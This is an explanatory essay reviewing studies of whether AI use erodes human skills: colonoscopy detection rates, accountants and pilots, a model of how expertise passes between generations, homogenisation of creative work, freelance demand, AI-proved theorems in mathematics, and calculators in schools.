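The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on or off automatically depending on the day.

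In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI, or 22.4%. The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Budzyń and colleagues also report the result as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding an adenoma in the two periods. The odds were 226 to 569 (0.397) before the AI and 145 to 503 (0.288) afterwards, which gives a crude odds ratio of about 0.73. The detection rate itself fell by about a fifth, less than the 27% fall in the odds. Adjusting for which doctor did each examination gives an odds ratio of 0.70, and also adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms gives 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89.

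The adjustment hardly changes the result, so differences in age and sex do not explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who are more likely to have them. However, adjustment can only account for recorded differences, and the reason for the examination was missing from the records of 37% of the patients. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. This freed places for patients on the waiting list, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. If patients who had been waiting were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even without any change in the doctors' skill.

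The examinations done with AI in those months give some reason to suspect this. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the autumn. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 trials in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. So either the Polish doctors had lost enough skill to cancel out the AI's help, or there were fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation. They suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had already lost some skill. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI before.

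Workload is another possible cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors who did nearly twice as many colonoscopies may have been tired or rushed. But the count covers only diagnostic examinations, and many of the extra ones may have replaced screening examinations, so the doctors' total work may have grown much less. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which would have helped to test this explanation.

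The fall was also very uneven. Among the 14 male doctors, detection dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Among the five women, it dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why detection fell further at some centres than others, but it is a weaker explanation for the overall fall, since nobody chose the four centres for having high initial rates.

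Osmani also doubted that a doctor with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. A letter to the journal from Levartovsky and Kopylov (published beside one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) gives the second explanation some support. It cites an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes over less of the bowel wall when AI was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that doctors wait for the AI's markings and no longer search systematically. A doctor could carry that habit into a day without AI and still be able to search properly when reminded. Patients would be no better off in the meantime, but reminding doctors would take much less effort than retraining them.

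Budzyń and colleagues left out sessile serrated lesions, another kind of precancerous growth. In their reply to the letters, they agreed that any loss might be larger for these lesions, which take more mental effort to detect. They also said their study was meant to suggest hypotheses rather than support firm conclusions. It had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so its results cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of any other changes that winter.

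### Contrary results from Japan and Norway

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) looked for a decline in doctors' adenoma detection over three years at a Japanese hospital that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% before the hospital introduced AI kept improving in examinations without it, and the others showed no significant change.

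An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, described this as reassuring, but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system and that the study left out beginners. Over three years, a slow loss of skill would have had time to appear, but the doctors also had time to improve for other reasons. If they would have improved faster without AI, a steady detection rate could hide a loss.

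In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) drew a more worrying conclusion from the same data. When the doctors worked without AI, they had found more large and dangerous growths, and had found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. Henry and East suggested that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across. They thought a distracting box on the screen would hardly make a doctor miss something so large, and that the patients more likely differed in ways the matching had not captured.

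The reply reports high-grade adenomas, the growths closest to becoming cancer, as 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, but the counts are 79 and 72, and 79 is only 3.4% of 2,356 patients. The 4.6% may be a share of all growths found, which would shrink whenever AI helped find more small growths, even if doctors missed no dangerous ones. Per patient, the rates of high-grade adenomas are nearly the same. The gap in cancers (31 against 16) remains, but if unrecorded differences between patients explain it, as Okumura and colleagues believe, such differences could have affected their other results too. Henry and East's objection concerns what doctors miss while using AI, so it has little bearing on whether their unaided ability fell.

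A Norwegian trial comes closer to the right test. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't need laboratory results. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

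| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Of the six experienced doctors, three did better afterward and three did worse. The confidence interval for that group includes a fall to roughly 23%, so a moderate loss is still possible. AI had also not helped these doctors while they were using it. People who pay little attention to a tool have little opportunity to become dependent on it, so the trial may be weaker evidence about doctors who rely on AI heavily.

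Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing could explain why the two results differ. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations in the same months as their examinations with AI, whereas the Norwegians did theirs after the AI was gone. If doctors got into the habit of waiting for the AI's markings, that would lower detection in Poland but wear off in Norway. This is plausible, but changes in the Polish patients would explain the difference equally well. The colonoscopy studies are weak evidence that experts do worse without AI in the short run, and no evidence of a lasting loss.

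### Accountants, pilots and other professions

A group of accountants did lose part of their expertise after a much longer period of automation. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an IT services company whose managers decided to stop using a non-AI program that handled the accounts for fixed assets, the buildings and equipment a company keeps for years. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the accountants had used the program for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time it was removed. Their work and the company's suffered until they found ways to cope.

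This is a case study of one company, and nobody had tested the accountants before the program arrived. Even so, different patients or a busy winter can't easily explain the result. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues stress that the loss may not be obvious while the system is running, because the accounts still come out right. Their later case study, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), describes how the loss can reinforce itself. As people rely on a system more, they become complacent, pay less attention to it, stop keeping up their own competence and check its output less carefully. Their skills then erode, and they and their managers may not notice. To find out, a company has to switch the system off for a while and see how well people work without it.

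Studies of pilots let us compare experts with more and less recent practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), cited in Budzyń and colleagues' reply, had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

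Neither group of researchers tested the same pilots before and after they began to use automation, so these results are not proof either. But they suggest that the mental skills in a job, which are the ones AI takes over, may fade faster than the physical ones.

Evidence from other professions is thinner. In a survey of US health workers that Lenharo reports, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but these figures don't show whether any had lost them. For breast imaging, Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. That resembles a change in effort more than a lost skill, since expecting help is enough to cause it. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were learning something new, so their lower quiz scores do not show that experienced programmers forget what they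 know. For lawyers, there is mainly Tapani Rinta-Kahila's prediction that the next generation may lack hands-on experience of the basics.

### How expertise could fail to reach the next generation

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation. Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of her day, and she thought the plants depended on skills that later operators would not have. AI could have the same effect in offices if it takes over the simple tasks that beginners do while they learn the difficult ones. A before-and-after test of current experts would not detect this, because each might keep every skill until retirement while fewer good experts were trained to replace them.

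*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents an economic model of this process. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each expert's project consists of N routine tasks. Machines can do I of them, and the expert hires N − I novices to do the rest. Novices pick up tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody can fully write down, by working beside the expert. In the next period, each of them is exactly as skilled as that expert was.

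The model has as many novices as experts. If each project takes four novices, only the best quarter of experts can run one, and every novice learns from one of them. Suppose machines then do half of the novices' tasks. Each project needs only two novices, so the best half of experts can run projects. Output rises immediately because the machines do the routine tasks better and more experts are working. But half of the novices now learn from experts who would not have been good enough to teach anyone before.

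The loss accumulates because those novices pass on what they learned. When skill follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far better than the rest, the market condition in Ide's model implies that skill grows by a factor of (N − I)^(1/α) per generation, where N − I is the number of novices per project and α is larger when exceptional experts are rarer. With α = 2, four novices per project would double skill each generation, while two would raise it by only about 41%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that growth can slow even when every novice still has a job, so employment figures for young workers are not enough to detect the problem.

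In an ideal market, novices would pay the best experts for training places. But they cannot borrow the money, because a bank could neither verify nor seize their future know-how, and wages in the model cannot fall below zero. Novices can therefore offer only their labour, which machines have made less valuable. The top experts automate without considering the value of the lost training places to the next generation, so automation can leave society worse off over time even though it raises output immediately.

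Ide also shows that the result can reverse if AI saves an expert so much supervision that she can run three projects instead of one. She may then train more novices in total, even though each project needs fewer, which makes skill grow faster. New kinds of work that need novices have a similar effect. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better but acknowledges there is little direct evidence on whether AI changes whom beginners learn from.

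The model also leaves out the possibility that beginners learn from the AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each did after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. This is weak evidence despite the 6,000 patients, because there were only three doctors in each group and rates vary widely between doctors. In the Norwegian trial, the rates of individual experienced doctors ranged from about 12% to 37% before any of them had used AI. The Polish trainees also did the whole examination themselves, with AI as a second check, so they got practice that junior lawyers miss when their firm has AI write the first draft.

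### When the joint result matters more

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that what looks like deskilling may be "skill reallocation", since patients want growths found and may not care whether the doctor could have found them without AI. Doctors who trust AI to spot growths can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about what they find. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the human skills needed when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading.

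How often the AI is available therefore matters. For a rough estimate, suppose that unaided detection falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, as it did in Poland, and that detection with AI rises to 36.4%, eight points above the old level, in line with the average of the 44 trials. Patients as a whole then do better than before if the AI runs in more than about 43% of examinations. But the Polish doctors achieved only 25.3% with AI, and at that rate patients would do worse than before even if the AI ran in every examination. The reply depends on AI delivering the gains its supporters expect, and these vary in ordinary practice. Zhou's own hospital tried AI for three months, found no significant improvement and stopped using it.

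Finding more adenomas is also only a means of preventing cancer. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports higher detection across US veterans' hospitals, but the researchers could not tell whether it led to fewer cancers. A conference paper covered by HMP Global Learning Network had a more encouraging result. Between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy, 0.11% of patients examined after AI was introduced had developed bowel cancer, compared with 0.21% of those examined before. Better equipment or changes in the patients between the two periods could account for some of the difference.

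Joint performance can also fall when the human stops contributing. If a doctor and an AI each find 80% of growths, and their misses are independent, together they find 96%. If the doctor only looks where the AI has drawn a box, they find 80%, because the doctor no longer catches what the AI misses. Averages can also hide the danger Bainbridge originally described. A system may do better than people in nearly every case but leave them helpless in the rare case where it fails, and in an aircraft that one case may matter more than all the others.

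Esko Penttinen, who studied the accountants with Rinta-Kahila, writes in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that workers must let go of obsolete skills to benefit from a technology, but that this becomes a problem when they remain accountable for a task they no longer understand. An accountant can safely forget long division because nobody will hold her accountable for the calculator. But if she has to sign the accounts, she needs to know enough to notice when the software has got them wrong.

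## Testing whether human creative ability declines

A decline in creative ability is harder to detect than a decline in accounting skill, because a story or a song has no correct answer to check it against. People arguing about creative decline also tend to conflate four questions: whether AI improves a single work, whether it makes many people's works more alike, whether people create less well once the AI is gone, and whether they still have a reason and an income to create. Only the third question is about people's ability.

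### How researchers measure creativity and variety

To test whether AI improves individual works, researchers ask judges to rate them without telling the judges which were made with AI. Judges usually rate both novelty and usefulness, since a random string of words is novel but useless.

To measure how similar texts are, most researchers use a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with related meanings get similar lists. The researchers treat two lists, A and B, as arrows and calculate the cosine of the angle between them, A·B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖), which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the two-number lists (4, 3) and (3, 4) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (4, 3) and (−3, 4) score 0. Researchers then average the scores of all pairs, or compare each text with the average of the others. Because an embedding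 mixes subject with style, a high score may mean that two stories share a plot or only that they share a tone.

Testing people's own ability requires a later task without AI. For income, the evidence comes from job postings, earnings and sales.

Suppose four people write a story about a lighthouse, first alone and then with the same chatbot:

| Writer | Plot alone | Rating | Plot with AI | Rating |
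|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A ghost haunts the keeper | 4 | The keeper finds his father's letter | 6 |
| Ben | Smugglers bribe the keeper | 5 | The keeper finds his father's letter | 6 |
| Chloe | The keeper's marriage fails | 6 | The keeper finds his father's letter | 7 |
| Dev | A goat eats the logbook | 7 | A goat eats the logbook | 8 |

Every rating rises, and the average goes from 5.5 to 6.75. But three of the six pairs of stories now share a plot, whereas none did before. Someone who reads only one story is better off, but there are now two plots across all four stories instead of four. We can't tell from the table whether Ana could still think of a ghost by herself next week, or whether a magazine would pay her for it.

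### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024) found the same pattern in the best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

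Stories by writers who could get five ideas from an AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by those who wrote alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which measured whether a story suited its audience and could become a publishable book. A single idea raised novelty by 5.4% and usefulness by 3.7%. The gains went mostly to writers who had done poorly on an earlier creativity test, which asked for ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. With five ideas, their stories became about as good as those of the most creative writers, whom the AI hardly helped.

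The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points when writers could get one AI idea and by 0.72 when they could get up to five. Each increase is roughly a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among people who wrote alone, though this does not mean that a tenth of the variety disappeared. The likely cause is that writers stayed close to GPT-4's suggestions, since their stories were over four points more similar to the AI's ideas than the unaided stories were.

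Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains by using the AI while readers as a group get a narrower range of stories. Access to five AI ideas improved the stories more than access to one did, but made them no more alike, so a larger gain in quality does not have to mean a larger loss of variety. The experiment cannot show whether anyone's ability changed, because nobody wrote a second story without help.

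### Replications and exceptions

Later experiments mostly agree. In *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), Doshi, Hauser and their co-authors report the same pattern in caption contests and collaborative storytelling. Independent replications are more persuasive. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes one by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced ideas that clustered together. It also cites Moon, Green and Kushlev's finding that essays by humans added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. However, that finding compares people with GPT-4 writing alone, and people who use AI for help may add much more variety than it does.

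The loss of variety can be large when everyone works on the same narrow problem. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Meincke and colleagues examined ideas for a toy and found that only 6% of the ideas from people with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% from people without it. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found less variety with AI in all 32 of its comparisons, but these come from only four studies, so they are much weaker evidence than 32 independent results would be.

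*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies and is a better guide to the typical size of the effect. Its conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. At that size, a typical work made with AI would resemble the other works more than about 63% of works made without AI do. Publication bias did not explain the effect, which was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport.

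Homogenisation also appears outside the laboratory. *AI与人* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes an analysis of more than 400,000 scientific articles. After ChatGPT's release, authors published more papers each, and the papers grew more alike in content and style. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a fashion for certain topics. The report also describes a study in which Indians who used AI autocomplete began to write more like Americans, which suggests that some cultures may lose more of their distinctiveness than others.

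Some of the uniformity may be only in the wording. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) studied over 880,000 texts and found that when language models polish a text, they keep its core content but make its style more like everyone else's. Variation between texts in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. A scientist who has AI correct her English may therefore sound more like her colleagues while still having ideas of her own.

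Switching to another company's chatbot may not make people's creative work much more varied. In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Dolan (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett gave creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Each chatbot did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. When the researchers turned up the randomness, the chatbots wrote nonsense.

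Changing how the AI helps can keep people's ideas more varied. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having the AI write its plots in the voices of ten different personas. The resulting stories were as varied as those of people who wrote alone. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people refined their own ideas while an AI asked them questions, and the ideas became more varied. When the AI made suggestions instead, the ideas became less varied in one experiment but not in another.

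The loss of variety therefore seems to come mainly from many people getting the same suggestions, rather than from an unavoidable effect of AI on its users. Still, a writer who sees only her own story has no reason to look for a chatbot with more varied suggestions. It is also hard to predict how the effect will change. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of AI, task and users. In most of them, a person was in charge and the AI assisted. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that AI now runs some writing processes from start to finish, with a person contributing at one stage. In those cases, the question is how much variety that person can add.

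### What people create after the AI is gone

None of this shows that people have become less creative, and de Rooij and Biskjaer told Dolan that their findings do not show that using AI reduces creativity. The relevant experiments measure how creative people are after the AI is taken away.

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 1,100 people in total for *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*. In one, 460 people had two minutes per object to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as using trousers as a flag. For the first three objects, some people saw seven ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4o, some saw seven strategies for coming up with ideas, and a control group saw nothing. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and tackled another object without help. On that object, people who had seen ready-made ideas were about as original as the controls. Those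 who had seen strategies were less original, and their ideas were more alike.

The other experiment used word puzzles in which the solver has to find one word that goes with three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". During practice, some of the 640 people saw GPT-4o's answers, some saw hints in the form of related words, and the rest had no help. In the test without AI, those who had seen hints solved 10.6 percentage points fewer puzzles than those who had practised without help (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). Those who had seen answers did not do significantly worse than the group without help.

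This is the reverse of what happened to the Turkish pupils, who learned less with plain GPT-4 but not with a version that guided them. The type of guidance may explain the difference. The pupils' tutor could respond to what they wrote, whereas Kumar and colleagues showed people a fixed list of strategies. They acknowledge that the list took longer to read than an answer and may have tired people. The strategies also came from SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist that predates large language models. A human teacher who gave everyone the same checklist might have narrowed their ideas just as much, but the experiment had no such group.

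The finding that ready-made ideas did no harm is not very reassuring either, because people made little use of them. They saw seven ideas per object but submitted just over five on average, and their submissions were less original than the AI's. The results for the experienced Norwegian doctors had the same limitation.

A longer experiment gave people more time to become dependent on ChatGPT. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, had 61 students do two creative tasks a day for a week. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days, and half of them had ChatGPT on the five days in between. By the sixth day, the students with ChatGPT had a total novelty score of 39.8, against 14.8 for those without it. (The score adds up the ratings of all a student's ideas, so submitting more ideas could also raise it.) On the seventh day, when nobody had ChatGPT, most of the gap disappeared,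 and the scores were 17.6 and 13.0.

The scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment do not support their conclusion that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run". The students who lost ChatGPT fell back to the level of those who had never had it, but not below, which is what one would expect if they had lost only the tool's help and none of their own ability. The paper says that the groups did equally well on a test a month later, but one of its tables shows the former ChatGPT users significantly ahead on novelty. Neither result suggests a decline, though with about 30 students in each group, the experiment could have missed one unless it was large.

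The result for variety is more worrying. At the start, answers were about equally alike within the two groups, with similarity scores of 0.35 and 0.36. A month after the experiment, when everyone listed uses for a sponge without AI, the former ChatGPT users' answers were more alike than the other students', with scores of 0.39 and 0.33. The former users may have picked up ChatGPT's phrasing or its approach to generating ideas. The evidence comes from one task with one object. If the researchers also treated every pair of answers as independent, they overstated their certainty, because each student's answers appear in many pairs.

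De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that homogenisation persists after people stop using AI, but they call this evidence preliminary because few studies have tested for it. Gupta and Shabista (2026), in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, argue that long use could erode people's ability to come up with ideas. They propose ways to measure such a loss but do not measure it. The experiments so far fit a lasting loss of variety better than one of quality, and no study has followed working writers or designers over several years.

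### Work and pay for writers, illustrators and musicians

People can keep their creative skills but stop using them for a living because clients no longer pay. Freelance platforms provided the clearest early evidence, since they record jobs and payments. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Hui, Reshef and Zhou compared freelancers in occupations where ChatGPT could do much of the work, such as writing, with freelancers in less exposed ones. After ChatGPT's release, the exposed freelancers got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less. A good track record did not protect them, and the best freelancers may have lost more than the others.

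*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) studied the jobs that clients posted for freelancers. Postings for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% compared with postings for jobs that need manual skills. After AI image generators appeared, postings for image creation fell by 17%. Freelancers do a lot of routine copy and stock illustration, so these figures do not necessarily apply to novelists or to artists with a following.

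Evidence from outside the platforms is weaker. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, but members who had lost work were probably more eager to answer. The most quoted figure for musicians is a 2024 forecast by CISAC, a confederation of the societies that collect royalties, that AI would put 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028. CISAC has a stake in the issue, and its forecast is not evidence that anyone has lost money. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that AI had generated about a third of the tracks it received each day, but these drew only about 0.5% of streams.

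Most of these figures predate the current models, so they are probably a poor guide to demand in December 2026. They do show that demand can fall within months, but no experiment has yet found a comparable fall in people's ability to create. People also create for reasons other than pay, and AI may weaken some of those too, such as the sense of ownership that the essay writers in Kosmyna's study partly lost.

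### Discovery in mathematics

In 2026 AI overtook mathematicians at proving new theorems, the task their profession rewarded most. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic,led a second advance in November, when he used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He posted four pages and a formal proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it.

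By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* These disclosures don't necessarily show how much the AI did. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, reports using AI to find references, write code and look for counterexamples, as well as to prove things.

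Some mathematicians took the year's results as a defeat. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote after the Navier–Stokes result that he did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. Two days after the announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, warned an audience of about 150 students and academics at Berkeley that the profession they were training for might not exist. They responded with anger and frustration.

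Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, make a more careful objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement posted by Tao (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solutions used to be a sign of something more valuable. A mathematician who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea, which others would then discuss, simplify and eventually put in a textbook. Solving problems was "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. AI can produce the solution without anyone gaining that understanding, and companies that treat problems as benchmarks announce results too quickly for the slow work that used to follow. The medallists also worry about students, because supervisors set them problems to develop their skills.

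More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but not everyone agreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. For example, the classification of finite simple groups is a human proof spread over thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb. He thinks it would be nothing new if interpreting a machine's proof took many mathematicians. The analogy is fair for one long proof but weaker for many, since AI can add new proofs much faster than people can interpret them.

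In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford complains that many recent statements confuse mathematicians' fears for their jobs with the purpose of mathematics. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but sees no reason to leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

People can learn from working on a problem that someone else has already solved. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He started with cubes, not knowing that Euler had settled that case more than 200 years before. The differences between the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. He discovered that repeating this procedure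 on nth powers always leads to the constant n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He failed to prove the theorem but learned a lot. Euler's proof did not stop him from learning because he had not seen it, but a child with a chatbot can get the answer in seconds.

There are also signs that people learn from results found by AI. In July, Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, which works through a result that AI had helped to find. Aaronson reported in November that experts had understood an AI proof of a quantum computing conjecture named after him. Idrissi has begun to work on ideas he had put off for years, but he still has to supervise the models closely. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models to criticise, then reads it critically himself.

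These people all learned mathematics before AI could do it for them. Their experience is evidence that trained mathematicians can learn from machine proofs, but not that students will become mathematicians by studying such proofs. No experiment has tested whether using AI makes mathematicians worse at proving theorems without it.

Whether people put in the effort to understand will depend partly on what universities reward. *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026) explains that open problems became prestigious because solving one is the easiest way to verify that a mathematician has done something new and interesting. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes that universities give academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as they have for proofs of open problems. Judging an explanation is harder than checking a proof, so committees would have to rely more on opinion.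 *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) suggests that committees consider talks, discussions and oral examinations as well as papers.

### The case that AI widens creation

AI's largest effect on variety may be that it lets more people create. The experiments on homogenisation don't measure this effect, because researchers fix the number of writers in advance and then measure how much their stories resemble one another. Suppose that 100 people writing without AI produce 80 different plots. If AI draws in another 200 people, and the 300 stories contain only 150 different plots, the average story is less distinctive, but readers have nearly twice as many plots to choose from. Doshi and Hauser found that the least creative writers gained the most from AI, which makes it more plausible that AI would help people with good stories but little writing skill to write stories they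 otherwise might not have written.

AI can also make new kinds of work possible. Etingof and Gerovitch expect it to uncover a large amount of interesting mathematics, which people could interpret and connect, and they want mathematicians to use it to repair errors in the existing literature. In the arts, the creativity researcher Alwin de Rooij thinks AI can also lead people away from their habits, although his own meta-analysis found homogenisation. 刘 reports his view and that of the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, who notes that new small cultures keep appearing even as globalisation reduces the number of languages. People may also react against uniformity, as some already do by avoiding words that sound like AI.

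This case depends on newcomers bringing their own material. If they accept whatever the chatbot suggests, the extra 200 stories may add few new plots. The case also depends on people reading the stories. Readers' time does not grow with the number of stories, and Deezer's listeners mostly ignored the AI tracks. Even if original work becomes easier for an unknown writer to produce, readers could have more trouble finding it.

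## Skills already handed to machines and when their loss is a harm

People handed some mental work to machines long before chatbots, so we can check a few old predictions. The contributor to Imagining the Digital Future who expected AI to erode everyday skills cited calculators and navigation apps as precedents. Researchers have studied both for years. They have also studied memory for facts people can look up, as well as chess and Go, which machines have long played better than anyone.

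### Calculators in schools

When pocket calculators reached classrooms in the 1970s, many parents and teachers feared that pupils who used them would never learn arithmetic. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many separate studies, tested this. Hembree and Dessart (1986) covered 79 studies and Ellington (2003) covered 54. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, report the effects of using calculators in standard deviations:

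| What the test measured | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, no calculator allowed | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, calculator allowed | +0.64 | +0.41 |
| Problem solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |

When the exam allowed calculators, pupils who had learned with one did much better than pupils who had not. The effect size was 0.64, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 74th. When the exam did not allow calculators, the two groups did about equally well, so the feared loss of arithmetic skill did not appear. A school that tested only with calculators would have greatly overestimated how much they improved pupils' arithmetic.

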